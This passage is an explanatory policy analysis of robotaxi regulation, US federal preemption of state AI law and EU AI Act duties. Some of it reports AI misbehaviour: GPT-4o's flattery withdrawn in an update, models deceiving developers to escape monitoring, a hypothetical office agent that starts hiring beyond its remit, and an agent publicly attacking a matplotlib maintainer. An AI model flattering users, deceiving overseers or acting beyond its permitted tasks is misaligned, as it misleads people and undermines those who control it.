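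But those figures combine city streets with freeways. Most of the 10,000 zones were probably on slower roads, in which case the failure rate on freeways was higher, possibly much higher. Workers at a freeway closure are also on foot where a car may be travelling at 65 mph. An excellent average record is therefore a good reason to leave the city service running, as the DMV did, but a weak reason to let driverless cars back on freeways before anyone has shown that the fix works.

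Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it would have had to choose between stopping the whole service and relying on Waymo to limit itself. A federal law that counted limits like this one as partial bans might leave the DMV with neither option.

### One update in place of three remedies

Suppose 3,000 human drivers habitually drive past stopped school buses. The police have to catch each of them, and each then has to pay a fine and learn to drive differently. If their cars also have bad brakes, the manufacturer must recall the cars and 3,000 owners must take them to a garage.

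Waymo changed the driving of 3,067 cars with one software update. Like a traffic ticket, the update was meant to prevent further violations. It also served as driver retraining, because it changed how the software behaves around buses, and under federal law it was the repair of a defective product. A software fix can involve a recall even when the fleet is tiny. In 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider after a rounding error shut down its driving system. The company corrected the code, and the resulting federal recall covered three vehicles.

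One software update can correct a whole fleet, which is probably the greatest safety advantage of software drivers. A human who learns from a near miss can't pass the lesson to every other driver by the next morning. But the cars in a fleet also share mistakes, including any that an update introduces or fails to remove.

The company still needs a reason to update its software, which has to come from a threat to its permit, a lawsuit, a regulator or concern for its reputation. Installing an update also doesn't prove that it worked. A recall that replaces a cracked brake hose on every car gets rid of the cracked hoses, but after a software recall it is certain only that the cars have new software. The cars have to meet more school buses, or realistic simulations of them, before the regulator can call the problem fixed.

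### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

All of this depends on the regulator finding out what happened. That can be difficult when the company holds the evidence, as California's DMV learned in 2023.

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, won permission that August to run a paid service throughout San Francisco day and night. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV didn't want to end the service, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

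On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Stopping was the right response, but the regulator most needed to know about the attempt to pull over.

Cruise showed DMV officials a video of the crash the next day. The DMV said that the footage it saw ended with the first stop and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video ten days later, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had meant to play the whole video, that a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that the employees hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

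Even in the account more favorable to Cruise, a regulator relied on a video call with the company and on what its staff chose to mention to decide whether to leave hundreds of cars on the road. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine over its reports of the crash. Losing its driverless permits cost Cruise far more. It never got them back, and General Motors announced in 2024 that it would stop funding the service.

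The 2026 rules address part of the problem. California's DMV can now suspend a permit if a company submits incorrect or misleading information in any report. It can also require video, braking commands and the sensor record from the 30 seconds before a crash. Manufacturers must keep that record for three years. They must also send the state their crash reports even if the federal government stops requiring them.

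The company still supplies all that evidence, including the DMV's copy of a notice that an officer leaves in a car. The California Assembly could not see how the police would check that the DMV had received it. A simple fix would be for the officer to send the DMV a copy directly, as the rules already require when there is no traffic stop.

Evidence from outside the company made a large difference in the Waymo cases. Austin's school district had its own cameras, and highway patrol officers saw the car on Interstate 280 themselves, so neither had to wait for Waymo to describe what its car had done. A video of the Interstate 280 encounter also spread widely.

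### What an AI agent has instead

The online shop's refund agent is also a driver of sorts, but fewer of these tools are available for controlling it.

**Permits.** A shop can usually put the agent to work without asking any government. The closest thing to a permit is the access the shop grants. It might let the agent make payments of up to $100 and require an employee to approve anything larger. That resembles a limit on where a robotaxi may drive, and the shop can tighten it within minutes. But the shop profits from the agent's speed, so it has a conflict of interest when it sets the limits. The developer can close the shop's account, much as the DMV can suspend a permit, but the developer would lose a customer.

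Test miles would be easier to require of agents than of cars, because an agent can process 50,000 invented refund claims in an afternoon without endangering anyone. Deciding what the test should cover would be difficult, since the same model may handle refunds for one customer and write software for another.

A fine can't deter an AI agent, so any penalty has to reach a company that can change the agent. Waymo writes the software, runs the cars and holds the permit, so a penalty on Waymo does this. The refund agent involves a developer, a software firm and a shop. If a regulator fines the shop because the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the shop can restrict the agent or stop using it, but it can't retrain the model. If the fault lies in the software firm's instructions, fining the developer won't help much either.

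Developers are well equipped to correct a model for all its users at once when they run it on their own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it made the model too ready to flatter and agree with users. The withdrawal worked much like a vehicle recall, except that no law required OpenAI to fix the fault or a regulator to check the result.

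Corrections don't reach every agent so easily. Businesses often stay on an older version of a model because a new one might disrupt a working system. California doesn't let a privately owned automated car drive itself until it has the latest available updates, but a business can generally keep using an older AI model for as long as the developer offers it. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't update the downloaded copies.

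Agents' mistakes are also harder for outsiders to see. Someone can film a car passing a stopped school bus, but a customer who is denied a refund sees only that one refusal, which might be correct. To find out whether the agent had wrongly refused a thousand other customers, an investigator would need logs that belong to the shop, the software firm or the developer.

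## United States proposals to separate rules on AI development from rules on AI use

Suppose a state wants investigators to be able to find out whether a shop's AI agent has wrongly refused refunds to a thousand customers. The state could require the shop to keep a record of every decision, or require the developer to build record-keeping into the model. Some federal proposals would allow the first requirement but might block the second.

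These proposals would have the federal government regulate how companies build AI models and the states regulate how people and businesses use them. Road law is divided the same way, with the federal government regulating car design and the states regulating driving.

### Why Washington would take development

A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in every state. If California made a developer change how it trains a model, customers in Ohio would get the changed model too, because the developer wouldn't want to train a separate version for each state.

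Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history published by the Carnegie Endowment, start from the familiar economic principle that the most local government able to handle a problem should make the rules, provided it also bears the consequences. Training AI models does not meet that condition, because California would choose the rule, but people elsewhere would bear much of the cost if it were too strict and much of the danger if it were too lax.

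Supporters also point to federal expertise. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists and sometimes classified information, and states would struggle to each hire their own team. The Commerce Department already has a small team, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The case for states regulating AI use is that they already oversee schools, landlords, insurers and doctors, and tend to hear first when something goes wrong locally. In Austin, for example, the school district's cameras caught Waymo's cars passing school buses.

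Supporters disagree about how much state law Congress should displace. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), who have sponsored the main House proposals, want to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). In testimony for a hearing on "AI at a Crossroads", Thierer asked Congress to stop any state AI mandate from reaching beyond the state's borders, a limit that could apply to many rules about use. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, opposes preemption on that scale but agrees that the federal government would ideally do most of the regulation of advanced model development.

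### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Congress first considered blocking state laws on both AI development and AI use. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on nearly all such laws. Its supporters shortened it to five years and tied it to broadband funding, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in WLF 2026) and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Super Lawyers' *State vs. Federal AI Regulation* notes that the order singles out Colorado's AI Act. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Unless Congress passes a statute, the department has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law already forbids the state's law.

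According to *AI Preemption*, the White House published a non-binding framework for such a statute in March 2026, with recommendations in seven areas. The White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

The bar on penalties goes beyond the division between development and use. Suppose criminals use a model to write thousands of fake refund claims, and the developer ignores repeated warnings. A state could prosecute the criminals but perhaps not fine the developer. In *Larsen*, by contrast, the court held that General Motors could be liable for making a crash worse even though it hadn't caused the crash. The framework's principle is sensible for a developer that could not have known about the fraud or stopped it, but hard to defend for one that could easily have stopped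 it.

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Section 121 would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any AI model", as quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says that states could still regulate what happens "upon or after the deployment" of a model. General laws on subjects such as civil rights and privacy would still apply, as would common-law claims, including product liability.

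Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and "preempt" other state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft's text makes no such distinction.

**The July bill.** After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Instead of barring state laws on development in general, it lists three subjects on which states could not impose new duties on developers:

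- disclosure of how they manage and test for catastrophic risk
- outside audits of that work
- reports to government about safety and security incidents

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, doing something without meaningful human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or evading control.

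| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What states could not do | Regulate the development of AI models | Add duties on developers in three listed subjects |
| What states would expressly keep | General laws, common-law claims, rules on use and deployment | General laws, rules on use and deployment, protection of minors, their own purchases and use of AI |
| How long the bar would last | Three years | No end date |
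| Main federal duties | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | The same, with different thresholds, plus emergency orders |

The power to issue emergency orders resembles the one California's DMV used to keep Waymo off freeways. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, its deployment or the developer's internal use of it after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. The federal government would therefore also have some control over use, though only in extreme cases.

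State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident and audit reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules, but they could not change those rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the same bargain in the 1990 nutrition labelling law, which gave food companies a single label and left states the power to enforce it.

**The position in December 2026.** The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The sponsors revised the July text in November, and its details may change again. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Senate talks between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stalled by the end of that month. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election,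 according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Congress had passed none of these measures by early December, so they face the same January deadline as the SELF DRIVE Act. The incoming Democratic majority in the House may help the bill less than Trahan's sponsorship suggests. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. But Public Knowledge, a consumer group that also opposed the draft, endorsed the narrower July bill, Capitol Releases reports.

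### Where existing state laws fall

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the clearest examples of development laws. Both require the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026 and added outside audits. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft closely tracked all three, with some differences:

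- California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and the June draft does the same, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.
- New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The draft allows up to $1 million per violation per day.
- The state laws cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The June draft left this out, though the July bill includes it.

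Even these laws cover more than development, since a developer's safety framework must also address its release decisions and its internal use of its models.

The official summary of the July bill says the preemption clause is aimed at these three laws. The clause itself is less clear, because it stops a state from enforcing a law that imposes "new substantive obligations". A state might argue that SB 53 isn't new, since it was in force before Congress acted. The sponsors plainly intend the clause to cover SB 53, and the word "enforce" supports that reading, but Congress could avoid the argument by deleting "new" or naming a date.

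California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI (Center Forward, 2026). It is mostly a law on use, so it would probably remain in force under either text.

As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act imposed duties on both developers and deployers of AI systems used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. These duties included documentation, assessments of the risk of discrimination, and reasonable care to prevent it. Legislators postponed the act to June 2026 after failing to agree on amendments. California's AB 316, which governs what companies may argue when someone sues them over harm from AI, also covers both developers and users.

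A law like Colorado's would work poorly if Congress divided it at the point of deployment. For example, an employer might have to assess whether its hiring system discriminates, and need the developer's documentation to do so. The June draft might remove the developer's duty to supply that documentation but keep the employer's duty to assess the system. The employer could ask for the documents in its contract, but a small business has little power to insist. The July bill would keep both duties, because discrimination in hiring isn't a catastrophic risk.

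### Five rules a state might write

Laws already on the books are complicated, so it helps to try the line on simpler ones.

| State rule | Development or use? | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers must report serious incidents during training | Development | Barred | Barred |
| No company may offer chatbot therapy to minors | Use | Allowed | Expressly allowed |
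| AI agents must identify themselves as AI | Mostly use | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Models must refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent | Both | Depends on the wording | Not expressly barred |
| Companies must log what their AI agents do | Both | Probably allowed for deployers, doubtful for developers | Allowed, unless the rule also requires incident reports |

**Incident reports from training.** This case is easy because only the developer is present during training. If a model tricks its developer's monitoring software, no customer is involved. Both texts would bar the state rule and replace it with a federal one.

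But the federal rule might not cover the same events. Under the June draft, neither the state nor the federal government would have required a report about the deceptive model unless the incident fitted another part of the definition. The July bill would require a report if the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. It would also bar states from requiring reports of lesser events that only "bear on" a model's potential for catastrophic harm, including near misses that the federal definition leaves out.

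A rule against offering chatbot therapy to minors is about as close as an AI rule can get to regulating only use, because a company can comply by checking ages and withdrawing the service, without retraining a model. The July bill also explicitly protects state laws on harm to minors.

The developer may still have to comply, since it may sell the chatbot directly to the public. Whether a rule regulates development is therefore a separate question from whether it applies to a developer. For example, a ban on selling chatbot therapy to children regulates a developer's business but not how it builds models.

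If the state bans any chatbot from acting like a therapist when a minor confides in it, a company can no longer comply by withdrawing one product and may have to change how a general-purpose model responds to distress. The Future of Privacy Forum expects laws on offering chatbots to survive the June draft more easily than laws that require changes to training or testing before release.

A rule that AI agents must identify themselves is a rule on use, because it concerns a conversation with a customer. If a shop's refund agent writes to customers, the shop can add a line to each message saying that an AI wrote it.

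Trahan's office says that the June draft would partly preempt California's SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. This example complicates the distinction between development and use, because a watermark also tells people that they are dealing with AI, and the duty depends on how many people use the service. If a watermark requirement counts as a rule on development, a state can't be sure that requiring a built-in signal to identify an AI agent counts as a rule on use. Requiring a written notice seems less likely to be preempted, although it serves the same purpose.

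A developer can train a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the company running the model can add a filter that blocks the answer. Most large developers do both. If a developer publishes a model, though, anyone who downloads it can remove the filter, and the refusal then depends mainly on training.

A state could write the rule in at least two ways. It could require developers to train models to refuse, which regulates development, or it could bar companies from offering the public a system that answers, which is worded as a regulation of deployment. Developers might have to do the same training to comply with either version. Under the June draft, a court would have to decide whether to judge the law by its wording or by what it makes companies do.

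The July bill avoids that question but gives an odd result. A state could not require a developer to disclose how it tests for dangerous answers, but nothing in the bill's list of three subjects stops the state from imposing the more demanding requirement that the model refuse to give them.

A developer might still challenge the refusal rule using *Geier*, the airbag case. Under the bill, auditors assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that an absolute state ban on certain answers upsets that balance. The argument seems weak against a ban on answers about nerve agents, but it would be stronger against a ban on all advice about laboratory chemistry.

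A duty to log what AI agents do resembles a rule about use, because agents act after release, but complying with it may require the developer's help. A shop that uses an agent can record every payment. If the agent runs on the developer's computers, though, only the developer may be able to record which tools it tried and which instructions it received. A state could require the shop to buy only agents that provide these logs, which would put pressure on developers without regulating them directly.

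The July bill would let states require developers to keep logs, because record-keeping is not one of the three subjects it would preempt. But it would bar a state from requiring a developer to send it the log whenever an agent escaped control, because that would be incident reporting. The state's attorney general could still opt in to receive the federal report.

The July bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer that runs an agent only on its own code hasn't deployed it. The developer is using the agent, but it isn't clear that the developer counts as one of the "deployers or users" whom states may still regulate.

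Only one of the five rules is purely about development, and it is the only one the July bill clearly bars. That is a good reason to prefer a list of subjects to a general line between building and using. A court can much more easily decide whether a law requires an incident report than whether it "specifically regulates development".

The list leaves some disputes open. Bullock has found little agreement among experts about what its exception for "generally applicable" laws means when Congress preempts AI law. The exception probably protects ordinary injury claims, but the July bill does not say so expressly, as the June draft did. The omission matters because the bill also bars any "other requirement" on its three subjects, and the Supreme Court treated common-law duties as state "requirements" in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A developer could use that decision against a victim who says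 the developer should have disclosed a catastrophic risk.

The July bill would remove some legal claims by making licensed auditors immune from suits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct.

### How much should Congress displace?

Fu and Phillips-Robins argue for federal rules on AI development. They examine aviation, food labels, medicines and nuclear power, and find that Congress has usually preempted state law for one of three reasons: conflicting laws were breaking up a national market, one state was setting policy for everyone, or the subject needed federal expertise. These reasons apply better to AI development than to most uses of AI.

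In September 2025, they didn't think the conflict had arrived. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 AI laws, but most were narrow. For example, 22 states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who hadn't consented. Since then, three large states have moved to regulate advanced models, which makes a patchwork more plausible.

So far, though, the state laws are fairly compatible. For example, a developer can meet both a 15-day deadline and a 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while the modest ones that became law matched what companies were already doing.

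The costs would rise if states started to require their own audits. If an audit cost $1 million and 20 states each required a separate one, a developer would pay $20 million for roughly the same findings. A single audit that every state accepted would avoid the duplication, and Congress could provide for one without taking over all regulation of AI development.

The argument from expertise is a good reason for the federal government to test models and employ more people who know how, but it does not justify preemption on its own. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current $15 million. Federal experts can test a model whether or not California also requires a report about it, so supporters of preemption must also show that the state rule interferes with that testing.

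Car emissions law offers a compromise. California set the first limits in the 1960s, and carmakers asked for a national standard when other states began to consider their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state limits but let California seek permission to set stricter ones, and carmakers adapted to two standards. The July bill has no similar exception, so a state that saw a danger early could only ask the federal government to act.

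Bullock thinks it is a mistake to try to settle the boundary all at once. People couldn't have divided authority over electricity sensibly in the 1880s, when power travelled only a few miles. By 1935, long-distance transmission had changed the industry and courts had struck down some state rules. That year, Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states, without trying to decide who should license electricians.

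Bullock concludes from this history that Congress should preempt narrow, well-understood kinds of state AI law, and that the state laws it preempts should correspond to the federal laws it enacts. If Congress passes a transparency law for advanced models, it can preempt state transparency laws for those models, but it has no reason to preempt state laws on driverless cars.

The July bill follows this advice much more closely than the June draft did. The draft would have removed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It would have imposed no replacement duty on smaller developers, and a federal agency would have run a pilot programme to create a template for documenting models.

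Bullock's gradual approach depends on Congress returning to the subject, but Congress rarely passes major technology laws. If it acts once and then does nothing for ten years, the process ends after its first step. The June draft addressed this by having the preemption expire after three years, which would have returned power to the states unless Congress acted again. The July bill dropped the expiry date. Its narrower scope makes permanent preemption less worrying, but AI is changing quickly enough that even a narrow list could soon be out of date.

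### When the federal rule doesn't replace the state rule

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned that the 2025 moratorium would create a "regulatory vacuum" because it offered no federal alternatives to the laws it would preempt. The group's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, objected in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft turned a floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

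Leaving a subject without rules isn't always a mistake. In 1978 Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' fares and routes and cut back the federal rules too, because it decided competition would do better. By then it had decades of experience with airlines, much more than it has with AI. Nobody has argued that competition will make AI companies report their own safety failures.

The July bill does provide federal rules, but its bar on state law is wider than its own duties in several places.

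Most of the federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the bar on state regulation protects developers of any "AI model". If a company trained a model with half that many operations, federal law would not require it to report a catastrophic risk, and states could not require it either. A judge might limit the bar because its headings refer to "frontier AI", but the operative words are broader.

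A developer must publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but sold almost nothing would have neither duty, and a state couldn't impose them. Current state laws probably wouldn't cover it either, since they also depend on revenue, but today a state can amend its law. An emergency order could still apply to the laboratory.

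*Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says that a Commerce Department official could raise, by regulation, the thresholds that determine which developers have federal duties. That would release some developers from those duties without returning any power to the states.

Companies might challenge the disclosure duties as compelled speech under the First Amendment. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that the preemption doesn't depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure duties alone, the bar on state disclosure laws could remain. Fu and Phillips-Robins partly answer this concern by pointing to the Supreme Court's holding that Congress can't bar state laws in a field without creating a federal scheme that regulates private companies there. But the audits and emergency orders would still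 be in force, and a judge might well find that they were enough of a scheme to sustain the preemption.

The sponsors could close most of these gaps with one clause that bars a state from imposing a duty on a developer only while a matching federal duty on that developer is in force. A developer would then never have to satisfy both a federal and a state version of the same rule, and a state could still act when there was no federal version.

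## Provider and deployer duties in the EU AI Act

Like Colorado's law, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on both the companies that build AI systems and the companies that use them, and it tries to make the builders pass on what they know.

Suppose the online shop needs warehouse staff. A developer has trained a general-purpose model, and a software firm has built a hiring agent on it. The shop pays the firm to use the agent, which reads applications, ranks candidates and books interviews.

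### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The software firm is therefore the provider of the hiring agent, the shop is its deployer, and the developer is the provider of the model. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) treat the model and the agent as two separate objects of regulation, even when one company makes both.

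The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The rest are systems for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas and includes recruitment. The shop's refund agent may run on the same model as a recruitment system and work in much the same way, but ordinary refunds aren't on the list. For the refund agent, the Act mainly requires that customers know they are dealing with AI.

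**The software firm.** Under Articles 9 to 15, the provider of a high-risk system must:

- identify and reduce its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse
- check the data used to train and test it, including for bias
- write technical documentation, and instructions that explain its limits
- build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee it
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose

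The firm then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For hiring systems, the firm does the assessment itself and no authority has to approve the result, much as American carmakers certify their own cars. After the sale, the firm must monitor the agent, correct faults and report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. A breach of discrimination law can count as a serious incident.

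Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any data it controls suits the system's purpose. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and stop using the system if it has reason to think it poses a risk. An employer must inform its workers before using the system on them, and must tell applicants that AI is helping to decide. Reed and colleagues point out that most of these are duties to take care, not to achieve a result, but they read the duty to suspend the system as absolute.

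Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model, which the Act calls the provider, to document how it trained and tested the model, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the provider to test it, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

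The software firm doesn't become a model provider just by adjusting the model for hiring. Under Commission guidelines described by Nannini and colleagues, the adjustment would have to use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations, which few hiring firms could afford. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could set a different threshold.

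| Task | Who must do it | Who has the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess the agent before sale | The software firm | The developer knows how it trained the model; the firm knows what it added |
| Keep logs | The firm and the shop, for the logs each controls | Whoever runs the computers, often the firm or the developer |
| Supervise the agent | The shop, with controls the firm designed | The shop knows the job; the firm knows the agent's usual mistakes |
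| Report a serious incident | The firm reports to the authority; the shop tells the firm first, then the authority | The shop sees its own applicants; the firm may see a pattern across customers |

The last row matters most for discrimination. If the agent wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants, a shop with 100 of them loses two people and probably never notices. A software firm with 500 such customers could find 1,000 wrong rejections if it has access to the logs and checks them.

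### Human oversight

Articles 14 and 26 divide oversight between design and operation. Under Article 14, the software firm must design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its rankings, stop it, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The firm can build the oversight measures into the agent or specify them for the shop to carry out. Article 26 requires the shop to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

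These rules set no minimum time for a decision, so the shop could give a well-trained recruiter with full authority 400 applications a day, the same as the number of claims its refund employee had to clear. A regulator could say that this isn't effective oversight, but the Act has no numerical standard it could cite.

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) identifies a related weakness in Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a system but not that anyone show they understood what it did. The paper contrasts this with LLVM, an open-source software project whose contributors must be able to answer reviewers' questions about AI-written code without going back to the AI. The shop could similarly ask the recruiter to explain, without consulting the agent, why a candidate came third.

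### The duties already in force

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The standards give providers a detailed way to show that they comply.

| Start date | Duties |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI; measures to improve staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 amendments relaxed |
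| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, with Commission fines possible from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including hiring |
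| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

In December 2026 the developer therefore has to document its model and share information with the software firm, but the Act doesn't yet require the firm to assess its hiring agent or the shop to appoint a supervisor. The firm and the shop must still obey data protection and discrimination law.

If the firm first sells its hiring agent before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply until the design changes significantly, and the firm can keep selling copies of the same version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Most AI products change too often for a private firm to rely on this exemption for many years, but the exemption still gives the firm a reason to release early and to describe later changes as minor.

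### How a deployer becomes a provider

A company can change roles under Article 25. A deployer, or anyone else, becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, for example in its instructions and sales material. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose assessed.

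*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example similar to the shop's, in which a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department later uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the original assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider and need to carry out a new assessment.

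Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the vendor's own settings to lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code. Or it might retrain the system on the past year's applications and slightly shift the results for different demographic groups. Schnurr notes that the classification depends largely on how broad the vendor's first assessment was. A vendor could try to cover almost any later change, but it would then have to show that the system would still comply after all of those changes.

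When the provider role passes to the retailer, the vendor is no longer the provider of that particular system but must still help the retailer comply. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. They also added fines for refusing, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a large company.

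### When the agent takes on a new task

Article 25 can also cover new tools, as long as somebody decides to add them. Suppose the software firm lets its hiring agent search the web for information about applicants. If the searches affect accuracy or bias, the firm has to assess the agent again, unless it planned for them in its original assessment. If the shop connects the search tool instead, it may become the provider.

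But an agent can also change what it does without anyone adding a tool. Suppose the shop uses a general office agent whose terms exclude hiring. A manager tells it to reduce December's overtime bill. The agent finds 300 old job applications in the shop's inbox, ranks them and invites 20 people to interviews.

The office agent has now done the work of a high-risk system, but the provider never intended it for hiring and the manager never mentioned hiring. If nobody changed its intended purpose, it isn't legally high-risk, so nobody had to test its rankings for bias and the shop had no Article 26 duty to supervise them. Schnurr concludes that the repurposing rule is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

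A regulator might reply that the shop is responsible for this use because it gave the agent a broad goal and access to the inbox. That would be a sensible way to assign blame, but it wouldn't produce the missing safeguards. The shop would become a provider only after the agent had ranked the applicants, and the assessment should have been done before the ranking.

A broad reading of the rule would also cover much more ordinary behaviour. Schnurr describes recruiters who use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills but still rank the candidates themselves. If that were enough, many businesses would become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. The concern is reasonable, although Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow reading.

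Nannini and colleagues take a stricter view of systems that are already high-risk. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its "behavioral drift", meaning changes in how it behaves while running, is untraceable. The software firm would therefore have to make the drift traceable or keep the agent out of hiring, and arguing over who is the provider wouldn't change that.

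They advise providers to begin by listing all the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. They also recommend limiting the agent's access through controls outside the model. An office agent that can read the calendar but not job applications can't start recruiting, even if it decides that recruiting would reduce overtime. For general-purpose agent platforms, they advise providers either to exclude high-risk uses by technical means as well as by contract, or to design for the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger.

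A different gap appears when a private individual runs the agent. In February 2026 an autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, an open-source project, and published a blog post attacking a maintainer by name after he rejected it. Manita and Amari argue that the provider/deployer distinction cannot resolve a case in which the "deployer" is itself an agent with no legal standing, but Article 3 requires a deployer to be a person or organisation. The case is harder when a person runs such an agent as a hobby, because the exception for non-professional use would leave it without a deployer.

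### Knowledge and control in different places

Reed and colleagues think the difficulty goes deeper than the definitions. Regulation normally assumes that the company it holds responsible both knows the risks of its activity and can control them. With AI agents, they argue, much of the knowledge and control lies elsewhere in the supply chain. They give three reasons why a company in the shop's position may not know about a risk:

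- A supplier knows about it but keeps it confidential.
- The supplier that created the risk doesn't know about it either.
- The risk comes from a combination of parts, each of which seems reasonable on its own.

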